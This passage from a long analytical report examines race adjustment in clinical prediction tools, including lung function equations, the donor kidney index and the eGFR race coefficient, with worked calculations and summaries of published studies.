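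Missing family histories cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, that it raised their risk as much as it did for White participants, and that the missing 2.5% didn't report it. They would make the group without a reported history only about 2% riskier, and the ratio would fall from 1.80 to about 1.76. For it to fall to 1.02, many of the reported histories would also have to be wrong, or a family history would have to matter less for Black patients for some other reason. Zink and colleagues obtained similar results after controlling for education, income and insurance, so race does seem to improve this prediction, but nobody knows exactly what it stands in for.

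If clinics began taking a thorough family history from every patient, developers would need to refit the model. Otherwise the race terms would keep correcting for a fault that the records no longer had.

### The arguments for and against race as an input

The main argument for including race, made by the thoracic surgeons and the defenders of FRAX, is that removing it can harm minority patients. In the diabetes example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model without race would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who stood to benefit. It would also screen about 9% of White patients for whom a test was not worth its costs.

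Coots and colleagues looked at the same problem and found that the harm was surprisingly small. The two models gave 94% of people the same advice, and including race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. To see why, suppose that finding a case of diabetes is worth 100 units. Screening is worth its costs above a risk of 1.5%, so a test must cost 1.5 units:

expected gain from screening = 100 × risk − 1.5

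A patient with a 10% risk gains 8.5 units from a test, and one with a 2% risk gains 0.5. Both models recommend screening the patient with a 10% risk. They disagree mostly about patients near the threshold, who have little to gain or lose. This reasoning, like the argument against equal error rates, is much weaker when treatment is scarce.

Using race has several drawbacks despite the gain in accuracy. It can encourage doctors and patients to think of race as a biological category. It also means judging individuals partly by a group average, an objection that *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* weighs against the risk of less accurate predictions for minority patients. The categories are also crude, and technicians at the lung function laboratory in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing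 Interpretation* sometimes inferred a patient's race themselves.

Patients seem to mind the use of race in clinical algorithms less than many doctors do. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input to a clinical calculator. Only 47% were comfortable with a postcode, which some developers now use instead of race. But between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the algorithm, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered. In another survey of 66 American lung specialists, 64% preferred race-averaged lung function equations and 9% race-specific ones.

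For diabetes screening, a gain of 0.2% seems small enough that a health system could reasonably give it up to avoid these drawbacks. It would be harder to justify giving up a larger gain, or one that went mainly to patients who already get too little care.

### How a lung function equation defines normal

Lung function testing is the clearest case of a race adjustment that can make the effects of a harm look normal. In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows out as hard as possible into a machine that records how much air comes out in the first second and in the whole breath. Tall people have larger lungs, so a doctor cannot interpret these volumes without knowing what is normal for someone of the patient's height.

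A reference equation supplies that expectation. Researchers fit it to non-smokers without diagnosed lung disease, and it predicts a healthy volume from a person's age, sex and height. The doctor then calculates:

percent predicted = 100 × measured volume ÷ predicted volume

Doctors also use a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the patient's result and the prediction. The lower limit of normal is usually the 5th percentile of the healthy group, a z-score of about −1.64, so one healthy person in 20 falls below it.

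Adding race to the equation changes what counts as healthy. An article from PNHP, an American doctors' organization, gives the example of a six-foot, 40-year-old man who blows out 3.5 litres in the first second. Under one common equation, this is a normal 91% of the predicted value if he is Black, but an abnormally low 78% if he is White. The predicted values must therefore be about 3.85 litres for the Black man and 4.49 for the White man. If polluted air or dusty work caused part of that difference, the equation treats the damage as normal for Black men.

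The modern adjustment of lung function for race began in 1974, when Rossiter and Weill studied Black and White asbestos workers and proposed a correction factor of 1.132. This in effect treated lung volumes about 12% smaller as healthy in Black men. They attributed the difference to body build. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that as of 1990 more than half of 181 North American laboratories still made no ethnic correction. The American and European thoracic societies began to recommend race-specific equations in 2005. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group, published equations with separate predictions for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average for everyone else.

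The two societies now recommend GLI-Global, a race-averaged equation that the same group released in 2022. It uses the 2012 data but gives the four groups equal weight, and it makes the same prediction for everyone of a given age, sex and height.

### What the race-averaged equation assumes

An equation without race may seem to make no assumption about why groups differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that it makes one anyway. If the whole gap between Black and White people's lung volumes came from differences in harmful exposures, the White prediction would be the right standard for a Black patient. If none of it did, the old race-specific prediction would be right. GLI-Global's prediction lies between them, and its position implies a share:

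implied share due to exposures = (race-averaged prediction − Black prediction) ÷ (White prediction − Black prediction)

Researchers used a national survey of 9,878 adults to find, for each group, the blend of the old group prediction and the old White prediction that best reproduced GLI-Global's z-scores. By this estimate, the equation behaves as if exposures caused 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and White people and 39% of the gap between Asian and White people.

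In the example of the two men, an equation set 62% of the way from the Black prediction to the White one would predict 3.85 + 0.62 × 0.64 ≈ 4.25 litres for both. Each man would then be at 82% of his predicted value, so the Black man would look less healthy than before and the White man healthier.

The 62% figure comes from averaging four groups equally, not from evidence about exposures. An equal average of only the Black and White predictions would have implied 50%, whatever the real cause of the gap. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others had earlier estimated the share of the gap due to exposures at 26.3% for Black adults and 6.6% for Asian adults. If those estimates are right, GLI-Global overcorrects and will make some healthy Black people look ill. But the estimates come from a survey of adults that probably captured little of what they breathed as children, when their lungs were growing, so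 the true shares may be higher.

A lung-function equation can predict death well and still be a poor guide to whether someone's lungs are healthy, so checking the equations against later illness does not show which is better. The race-specific and race-averaged versions predict symptoms, hospital visits and deaths about equally well. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also tried a deliberately absurd equation that expects the same lung volume from every adult, regardless of age, sex or height, and it predicted deaths better than either of the others. This is probably because older people have smaller lung volumes and are more likely to die, so a score that ignores age when setting the expected volume partly measures age.

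### Who gains and who loses

Projections from 2024 come from applying both equations to a national survey and scaling the results up to the US population. The table shows the expected changes from adopting GLI-Global.

| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without obstructed airflow | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
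| Failing the lung standard for firefighters | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates. But the direction of the change in diagnoses is fairly certain. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that, in a cohort of Black and White people, the new equation classified nearly 40% more Black people as having restricted lungs.

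Removing race from lung function assessments helps a Black patient with undiagnosed lung disease, because a doctor is more likely to investigate. It also helps a Black veteran whose disability rating was too low. Mass General Brigham's *efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes a 2025 proposal to compensate people for such past underestimates. But a Black applicant to a fire department may lose a job even though their health hasn't changed.

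Surgeons who interpreted lung-function results with race-neutral equations were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients, because the patients' lungs seemed weaker. Some of those patients may have avoided dangerous complications, while others may have missed an operation that could have cured them.

This pattern arises because two measures of fairness, equal selection rates and calibration, conflict. Race-specific equations give Black and White people similar distributions of scores, so they come close to equal selection rates. But in a 2012 analysis that Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe, Burney and Hooper found that Black and White people with the same measured lung volume had the same risk of death. Race-specific equations give the Black person a better score despite this equal risk, so race-averaged scores are closer to calibration.

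As long as average lung volumes and outcomes differ between the groups, no equation can meet both standards. Calibration matters more in a clinic, where a doctor needs to know how much danger a patient is in, so the change seems right there even if 62% is too high. Calibration is a weaker reason to use the new equation in hiring. An employer should first show that the cut-off identifies people who cannot do the work safely, and a direct test of the work would probably be better than either equation.

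### Finding the factors behind a race term

Averaging the groups does not explain why they differ. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, propose a method for finding measurable factors that could take the place of race. It has five steps:

1. Assemble data on healthy people from more than one population.
2. Choose factors that could plausibly affect the outcome.
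3. Add them to an equation one at a time and see how far each reduces the difference between racial groups.
4. Build new equations with the useful factors and without race.
5. Compare these with equations that include race, both in the original population and in a different one.

The third step uses a simple calculation:

share explained by a factor = (racial gap before adding it − racial gap after adding it) ÷ original racial gap

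They applied the method to 156,526 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 3,367 in American national surveys. After adjusting for age and sex, Black participants' full breaths were 871 millilitres smaller than White participants' in the British data and 687 millilitres smaller in the American data. Standing height explained 17% of the British gap and 5% of the American gap. Sitting height explained a further 8% of the British gap and 26% of the American gap. Two people of the same height can have trunks of different lengths, and a longer trunk has more room for lungs.

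Dust, smoke and fine particles explained almost none of the gap, although they affected lung volumes. Exposures could still be a cause because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a person's current circumstances don't reliably show their lifetime exposure, especially in childhood.

Adding sitting height and waist circumference to the equation reduced its average error for Black Americans from 0.62 litres to 0.47. Adding race as well then improved it by only 0.9% in this population. But in the British data, which the researchers had used to fit the equation, adding race still reduced the error for Black participants by 40%.

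Race also transferred badly as a predictor to groups missing from the original data. British records had no Hispanic category, so the researchers had to classify Hispanic Americans as "Other". Including race increased the error for them by 36%. Including immigration status also made predictions much worse for Hispanic Americans, although it improved them for Black and Asian people in Britain.

Adjusting for a measured factor, like adjusting for race, can make a harm look normal. If a large waist reduces someone's lung volume, an equation that adjusts for waist size will treat the reduction as normal. Sitting height may partly reflect childhood nutrition, so adjusting for it could hide the effects of a poor diet. Developers therefore need to ask of every input, as they did of race, whether a standard for healthy lung function should adjust for it.

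### The donor kidney index

American transplant centres use the Kidney Donor Profile Index to judge kidneys from deceased donors. A low percentage means a kidney should last longer than most, and the percentage affects which patients are offered the kidney first. The original formula used ten facts about the donor, and being Black or having hepatitis C raised the percentage.

Race was partly a proxy for variants of the APOL1 gene, which affect how long a donated kidney lasts. Tipton and colleagues, in their review for the American government, describe a 2017 study that replaced race with the donor's APOL1 genotype in an index that predicts which donated kidneys will fail. The index's score rose from 0.59 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain was small because the index predicts poorly with either input, but using the genotype would remove an undeserved penalty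 for Black donors without the risk variants.

The national transplant network removed race and hepatitis C from the index on 31 October 2024 without adding the genotype. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year after the change with the year before. Black donors' share of kidneys in the best band rose from 6.9% to 16.9%. The table shows the percentage of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted.

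| Index band | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% (best) | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 21–34% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35–85% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86–100% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Overall use of Black donors' kidneys rose by 4.6 percentage points, but it fell within every quality band. He et al. suggest that some centres may still be judging these kidneys by the donor's race. The fall within bands is weak evidence for that, because the new formula moved kidneys between bands. Suppose surgeons use 90 of 100 kidneys in a good band and 40 of 100 in a poor one. The new formula then moves the poor band's 50 best kidneys, 30 of which surgeons use, into the good band. Use falls from 90% to 80% in the good band and from 40% to 20% in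 the poor one, although surgeons have made the same decisions.

Comparing donors with similar scores in the same year is more informative. Before the change, surgeons used Black donors' kidneys more often than other donors' kidneys in every score band, which suggests they thought the race penalty was too large. Afterwards, they used Black donors' kidneys less often than others in three of the four bands, which suggests they thought removing the whole penalty went slightly too far. The comparison is approximate because the bands are wide.

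Use of other donors' kidneys also rose, by 2.0 points. If use of Black donors' kidneys would have risen by the same amount without the reform, the reform added about 2.6 points, or roughly 100 kidneys in the year. Two earlier studies in Tipton and colleagues' review had forecast 50 to 70. The estimate of 100 is uncertain because the transplant authorities changed other rules in the same period. Total transplants from Black donors fell from 2,838 to 2,765 because hospitals recovered fewer kidneys from them. It will take years to learn whether patients do worse because the index no longer reflects the risk from APOL1, even indirectly.

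### Why deleting race does not blind a model

Removing race from an equation with a few inputs has a predictable effect, because age, sex and height contain little information about race. But deleting the race column from the data of a model that uses images or full medical records does not remove the information about race, because the other data still contain it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite studies in which AI models identified patients' race from chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds with high accuracy, although people can see no sign of race in these images.

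Records also contain many clues to race that are easier to explain. Tipton and colleagues found that five of the 31 algorithms they examined used inputs that can act as proxies for race, such as medical costs, past use of care or social circumstances.

A model that can recognize race does not necessarily rely on it to make a diagnosis. Researchers have to test whether it does, for example by retraining the model on one racial group, as in the knee study. Hospitals need to record patients' race even if no algorithm uses it, because without it they cannot compare a model's errors between racial groups.

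An algorithm can be biased without inferring race. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American hospitals planned to ration intensive care using SOFA, a score of organ failure that does not include race. Tipton and colleagues describe several studies in which Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. Under the strictest rationing scheme in one study, 15.6% of Black patients would have wrongly lost priority.

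### What the systematic review found

Of the 58 studies in the review, 44 tested ways to reduce bias in an algorithm. The most common method was removing race, which 24 studies tested, but 19 of these were about kidney function equations, so they provide little evidence about other tools. Removing race did not make predictions worse in the two lung function studies, and it did not affect the accuracy of the donor kidney index. It improved a model of postpartum depression, but not as much as reweighting the data to better represent groups of patients.

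Three studies each added race to an algorithm that lacked it. One then found smaller differences between Black and White patients in how well a heart-risk score matched early signs of disease. Another found no improvement in heart-risk predictions for patients with high blood pressure. In the third, adding race to a stroke model made predictions about 1% closer to the true risk for Black patients and left them unchanged for White patients.

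The review also gives examples of algorithms that reduced disparities, some that used race and some that did not. Before American hospitals adopted a new score for allocating lungs, which did not use race, 43.8% of Black patients on the waiting list died or became too ill for a transplant within three years, compared with 30.8% of White patients. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. A revised system for allocating kidneys, which included ethnicity, narrowed the gap in how often Black and White patients joined the waiting list. So whether an algorithm includes race is a poor guide to its effect on disparities.

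Tipton and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited. They judged only eight of the 44 studies to have a low risk of bias, and 26 compared models or simulated their effects without observing changes in care. The only randomized trial was about warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies between people. Adding genetic information to the dosing algorithm did not improve control of the drug overall, and control was worse for Black patients than for White patients. Another study found that standard dosing algorithms may overestimate the dose by 30% for patients of African ancestry who carry a particular gene variant. A genetic test can be a better input than race, but only if it covers the variants that matter in each group.

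## How the race coefficient in kidney equations worked

Kidney equations are an unusually good test case for race adjustment because researchers can check the estimates against a direct measurement of glomerular filtration rate (GFR). GFR is the millilitres of plasma the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of about 100. A GFR that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, and guidelines recommend referral to a kidney specialist below 30. Once it falls to 20, an American patient can begin to gain waiting time for a transplant.

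Measuring GFR is slow and expensive, so doctors usually rely on an estimate (eGFR) calculated from the level of creatinine in the blood.

### Creatinine, filtration and muscle

Muscles store energy with the help of a compound called creatine, which breaks down into creatinine. This waste product enters the blood at a steady rate, and the kidneys remove it, mostly by filtration. When a patient's condition is stable, the level in the blood settles where removal matches production:

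creatinine level ≈ creatinine produced per minute ÷ plasma filtered per minute

If filtration halves, the blood creatinine level doubles. But the level also depends on production, so someone who makes 10% more creatinine will have a level about 10% higher with equally good kidneys. About 98% of creatinine comes from muscle, so a blood test can wrongly suggest kidney disease in a bodybuilder and miss it in a frail patient. Any equation based on creatinine therefore has to estimate how much the patient produces. Age and sex help because, on average, older people and women have less muscle.

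### Where the coefficient came from

The 1999 equation came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, a trial of low-protein diets. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues, 2022) reports that 88% of the study's 1,628 patients were White. Black patients had higher creatinine than White patients with the same measured GFR, so the researchers multiplied the estimate for Black patients. The multiplier was 1.18 in the original version, which used two more blood tests, and 1.212 in the simpler version that laboratories adopted.

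All the patients in that trial had kidney disease, and the equation was less accurate for people with healthy kidneys. In 2009 a research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, produced a replacement from 10 studies with 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. According to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies*, the group then checked it on 3,896 people from 16 other studies. The group used ordinary regression on logarithms, which turns each added weight into a multiplier. The multiplier for Black participants was 1.159, meaning that their measured GFR was, on average, 15.9% higher than that of other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level.

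The Black and non-Black participants differed in other ways too. The tables in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) show that 11% of the Black participants had diabetes, compared with 37% of the others. Candidates for kidney donation, who are mostly healthy, made up 3% of the Black participants and 17% of the others. The regression did not adjust for either difference, so the race term may have absorbed part of their effects.

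Later samples gave different results. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, found a coefficient of 12.8% among 1,248 Americans with kidney disease. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues cite a European study that supported a coefficient of only about 8%. They also cite a study of healthy Congolese adults in which the 2009 equation, with its coefficient, overestimated GFR by 14.5 on average. The 1.159 coefficient therefore described certain groups of Black Americans, and there was never much reason to apply it to Black people in general.

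### How well the muscle explanation has held up

The usual explanation for the coefficient is that Black Americans have more muscle on average. Williams (2023) gives the fullest defence of the coefficient in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, and points out that the researchers derived 1.159 from a difference between Black and non-Black patients in their data, not from muscle measurements. They offered muscle as a reason for the difference, so disproving that explanation would not remove the difference itself.

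Williams also collects evidence that the muscle explanation is right. A national survey found that Black Americans had 11% more muscle than White Americans. Dialysis removes about 40% more creatinine per week from Black men than from White men of the same age and weight on the same dose. These patients have little kidney function left, so the difference must come mainly from how much creatinine their bodies produce. Muscle could also explain why the coefficient fails in Africa. Black adults in Ghana average 47.5 kg of fat-free mass, compared with 58.6 kg for those in the United States.

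A small French study that Williams cites used scans to measure muscle in the lower back, and adjusting for it removed almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and White patients. But Black men had only 12% more muscle area than White men and excreted 41% more creatinine. If creatinine rose in proportion to muscle area, muscle would explain less than a third of that difference.

Hsu and colleagues' larger study is the main evidence against the muscle explanation. The researchers had data on participants' height, an electrical estimate of their fat-free mass, and the amount of creatinine in a full day's urine, a fairly direct sign of how much the body produces. Adjusting for fat-free mass reduced the race coefficient only from 12.8% to 12.4%, and adjusting for urinary creatinine reduced it to 10.7%. The best combination of measurements reduced it to 8.7%, leaving about two thirds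 of it unexplained. Diet did not explain it either, since Black participants reported eating less protein.

Williams replies that electrical estimates of muscle are inaccurate, and that adjusting for a badly measured cause removes only part of its effect. The objection is fair and also applies to urine collections, because patients forget to collect some of their urine. The unexplained two thirds is therefore an upper limit.

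*African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* (Sharma, Astore and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent, genetic explanation. The study covered 18,979 Americans with mixed African and European ancestry and no diagnosed kidney disease. Those who had inherited one stretch of chromosome 15 from African ancestors had higher creatinine. That stretch contains GATM, the gene for an enzyme that makes creatine. The variant most strongly linked to creatinine has a frequency of 41% in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in Europeans. A score based on ten variants fully accounted for the link between African ancestry and creatinine.

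The score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose variants partly for being more common in people of African ancestry, then tested the score on the same participants. They also did not measure GFR. But if the GATM finding holds up, race was partly a proxy for a gene variant, much as it was for APOL1 in the donor kidney index. If the variant has a frequency of 41%, about a third of people would carry no copy, but the coefficient still raised their results by 15.9%.

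The higher creatinine of Black Americans at the same measured GFR is well established. Muscle probably explains some of the difference, but nobody has yet shown how much.

### The equations and a worked case

The 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the bracket and "max" the larger, so at least one of these terms always equals 1. The two terms make the estimate fall more steeply once creatinine rises above κ.

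In 2021 the same research group fitted the equation again to the same data, this time without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

κ is unchanged, and α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Leaving out race changed every other number a little.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, dividing the creatinine by 0.9 gives 3.889. The "min" term is therefore 1, and creatinine affects the estimate only through the "max" term.

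| Equation | Constant | Creatinine term | Age term | Race term | eGFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, not recorded as Black | 141 | 0.1936 | 0.6795 | 1 | 18.5 |
| 2009, recorded as Black | 141 | 0.1936 | 0.6795 | 1.159 | 21.5 |
| 2021, any race | 142 | 0.1960 | 0.7103 | none | 19.8 |

(Inker and colleagues print the 2009 age factor as 0.9929, which lowers the first two results by 0.1.)

Under the 2009 equation, this patient could gain waiting time for a transplant unless his record listed him as Black. He qualifies under the 2021 equation whatever his race. Under the 2009 equation, a man of his age reached the qualifying eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of 3.29 mg/dL, or 3.72 mg/dL if he was Black. If a Black man's eGFR was falling by 3 a year, the coefficient delayed his eligibility by about a year.

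Whether that delay was wrong depends on his measured GFR. If it was 21.5, the estimate with the coefficient was right and he had not yet reached the threshold, but if it was 18.5, the coefficient deprived him of waiting time he was due. The blood test cannot show which is correct, because even the better equations are imprecise for individuals. An estimate is usually considered accurate if it falls within 30% of measured GFR, so an accurate estimate of 21.5 could correspond to a measured GFR anywhere from 16.5 to 30.7.

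### Accuracy in each group

Inker and colleagues compared the equations with measured GFR in 12 studies not used to develop them, covering 579 Black participants and 3,471 others. The table shows the median error. A plus sign means the equation overestimated GFR, making the kidneys look healthier than they were. The last two columns show the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR.

| Equation | Error, Black | Error, others | Gap | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, others |
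|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with coefficient | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009 creatinine, coefficient dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2012 cystatin C | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 2012 creatinine and cystatin C, with coefficient | +2.5 | +0.6 | 1.9 | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

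The 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' GFR. Simply dropping the coefficient, as some hospitals did, produced an underestimate nearly twice as large. The 2021 creatinine equation underestimates Black participants' GFR by about as much as the 2009 equation overestimated it, and it overestimates everyone else's by 3.9 instead of 0.5.

Refitting could not have closed the gap, because an equation without race gives the same result to any two people with the same age, sex and creatinine. If true GFR is on average 7.6 higher for Black people than for non-Black people with the same values, the average errors for the two groups must differ by 7.6. Changing the constant only divides that difference between the groups differently. Inker and colleagues confirmed this by varying the weight of Black participants in the development data from 0 to 100%, which changed the errors in each group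 but not the gap between them.

The difference in error between the groups is also more reliable than the error measured for either group. Laboratories measure GFR in slightly different ways. When the researchers corrected for this, the 2009 equation was accurate for Black participants and underestimated GFR in the others, but the difference between the groups stayed the same. So it is uncertain whether the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' GFR, but fairly certain that its errors differed less between the groups than those of the 2021 creatinine equation.

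*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis by Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), found that the bias of creatinine equations for Black participants varied between studies, from overestimating GFR by 9.0 to underestimating it by 12.3. The pooled average was an underestimate of 2.1, but it combines equations with and without race, so it is weak evidence about either kind.

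### Grouping patients by their true or their estimated GFR

Zelnick and colleagues found that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR in Black patients whose measured GFR was below 45. This much-cited result seemed to show that dropping the coefficient made the equation more accurate where accuracy mattered most. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* with data from the same cohort. They found an overestimate of 4.0 in these Black patients, but also one of 3.2 in non-Black patients with a measured GFR below 45, to whom the coefficient had never applied.

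The explanation is regression to the mean. When patients are selected for a low true value, an imperfect estimate tends to be closer to the average, and therefore too high. When the researchers instead selected Black patients whose estimate was below 45, the equation was too low by only 0.7.

Selecting patients by their estimated kidney function tests calibration, which suits a doctor who has only the estimate. To find out how many patients with failing kidneys the equation overlooks, it makes more sense to select by true kidney function, which is closer to testing for equal error rates. But even in Zelnick's analysis, the racial difference was 0.8, so most of the overestimate did not come from the coefficient.

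### What cystatin C adds

Cystatin C is a small protein that nearly all cells make at a constant rate and the kidneys filter freely. Its level in the blood depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu and colleagues found that cystatin C levels differed by 0.03% between Black and non-Black participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR. Because the difference was so small, adding a race term to an equation based on cystatin C did not improve it.

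Cystatin C has other weaknesses. Body weight, thyroid function and steroid drugs affect it, and the test costs more. On its own, it was no more accurate for individuals than creatinine. Using both markers works better because their errors have different causes and partly cancel. The 2021 equation that combines them puts about 90% of estimates within 30% of measured GFR in both groups. Its gap between the groups is 3.0, about the same as the 2009 creatinine equation achieved by using the patient's race.

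The combined equation is therefore the best answer to the dispute where a laboratory can offer it, at least for outpatients. The studies excluded seriously ill people, and *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that they mostly excluded cancer patients too.

### The case that the coefficient delayed care

Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues ask what a doctor should do for a 45-year-old man with one White parent, one Black parent and a creatinine of 2.5. By the 2009 equation, his eGFR is 29.9 if his record says he is White, which calls for a referral to a specialist, and 34.6 if it says he is Black, which does not. (They give 30 and 36, but the second figure is slightly higher than the equation produces.) His kidneys are the same in both cases, so however accurate the equation is on average for each group, the race on his record is not a sensible basis for deciding whether he sees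 a specialist.

Critics also point out that Black Americans develop kidney failure about three times as often as White Americans, yet the coefficient made their kidneys look healthier at every level of creatinine. Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, applied the 2009 and 2021 equations to 1.5 million adults in the American military's health system. Under the 2009 equation, a GFR persistently below 60 was less common among Black adults (1.47%) than among others (2.26%). Under the 2021 equation, it was more common among Black adults (2.32%, against 1.58% of others). The number of Black adults with a GFR below 20 rose from 144 to 191.

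In *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024) expect such changes to bring earlier diagnosis, referral and transplants. They work for the National Kidney Foundation, which had recommended the new equation. A commentary published on PracticeUpdate cites a projection that removing the coefficient would make 14,000 more Black patients eligible for a transplant and 60,000 more eligible for referral to a specialist.

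These figures show that the coefficient affected care, but not that it hid disease. Any equation that lowers everyone's result will lead to more diagnoses of kidney disease. Oliver and colleagues had no measured GFR, so they couldn't tell how many of the newly diagnosed patients were ill. The higher rate of kidney failure in Black patients doesn't prove that disease was hidden either, because the disease could progress faster in them once it begins.

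### The case that removal does harm

Williams's central argument is that patients with the same creatinine level can have different kidney function, so giving both men in the worked case the same result would not treat them equally. Under the 2009 equation, Black and non-Black patients qualified for the same treatment at the same expected GFR, which is what fairness requires if treatment should depend on need.

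By Williams's figures, the 2021 equation would give 434,000 more Black adults a diagnosis of kidney disease and move 584,000 to a more severe stage. It would also remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults and move 4.59 million to a milder stage. Some of these people will miss treatment they need. Williams would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients.

An estimate that is too low can also hurt the Black patients it is supposed to help. Doctors should avoid prescribing the diabetes drug metformin below a GFR of 30, so a patient whose true value is 33 may lose the drug because the estimate is 29. Doctors may also reduce doses of antibiotics or chemotherapy too far, withhold a scan that uses contrast dye, or turn away a healthy relative who wants to donate a kidney. Non-Black patients face the opposite risk of getting doses too high for their kidneys. Hsu and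 colleagues thought a difference of 12.8% was large enough to change such decisions and advised against removing race from creatinine equations.

Williams is right about the averages, but the argument is weaker for patients far from them, and the 2009 equation may have erred in the direction its critics feared. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which errors do more harm, and that depends on the decision. Near an eGFR of 20, an estimate that is slightly too low lets a patient start accruing transplant waiting time early, which somewhat disadvantages others on the list. Near 30, the same error brings a specialist's attention but may mean the patient can't take a drug. The same equation is used for both decisions, so no constant can suit both. For a decision as serious as stopping chemotherapy, a cystatin C test or a measured GFR is better than either creatinine equation.

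### The clinician reading raw creatinine

All these comparisons are with measured GFR or another formula. The human baseline is a clinician who judges kidney function from a creatinine level without an equation, as most did before laboratories began reporting eGFR automatically.

The 2021 equation gives a GFR of about 86 for a man of 25 with a creatinine of 1.2, and about 46 for a woman of 80 with the same creatinine. A doctor who treats 1.2 as nearly normal for everyone will miss the woman's kidney disease, and this error is many times larger than the effect of the race coefficient. An equation that includes age and sex is almost certainly more accurate than a single cut-off for everyone.

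The racial comparison is less clear. A clinician who uses the same creatinine cut-off for everyone underestimates Black patients' kidney function relative to other patients', as the 2009 equation does without its coefficient. Against that baseline, the coefficient reduced racial bias, but it could have delayed Black patients' referrals even while making estimates more accurate. Suppose a clinician refers every 45-year-old man whose creatinine reaches 2.5. A man with one Black parent then sees a specialist at that level regardless of the race on his record. If the clinic switches to the 2009 equation and refers patients whose estimated kidney function is below 30, he sees a specialist at that level only if he is recorded as White.

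Real clinicians may have taken race into account themselves. Some had been taught that Black patients have more muscle, and may have discounted a high creatinine level by much more than 15.9%, or by a different amount for each patient. They could also see things the equations leave out, such as an amputated leg or an athlete's build. Judging muscle by eye might have been fairer than judging it by race.

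There is very little evidence on what unaided clinicians did. None of the twelve arguments against the coefficient that Williams collected uses a comparison with them. Inker and colleagues observe that awareness of kidney disease grew in the same two decades as automatic reporting of eGFR, but many other things also changed in those years, and the observation is not about race.

The experiment would be easier here than in most of medicine because researchers can check the clinicians' answers against measured GFR. They already have this measurement, along with creatinine and race, for the 1,248 people in Hsu and colleagues' study. They could ask clinicians to judge whether each person's GFR was above or below 30, show race to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, and compare each group's errors with those of the 2009 and 2021 equations.

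## How the kidney coefficient was removed and what followed

American kidney specialists dropped the race coefficient without waiting for that experiment. Individual hospitals acted first, and a national task force then recommended the 2021 equation. The transplant system later banned race from its calculations and gave Black patients credit for lost waiting time.

### From single hospitals to a task force

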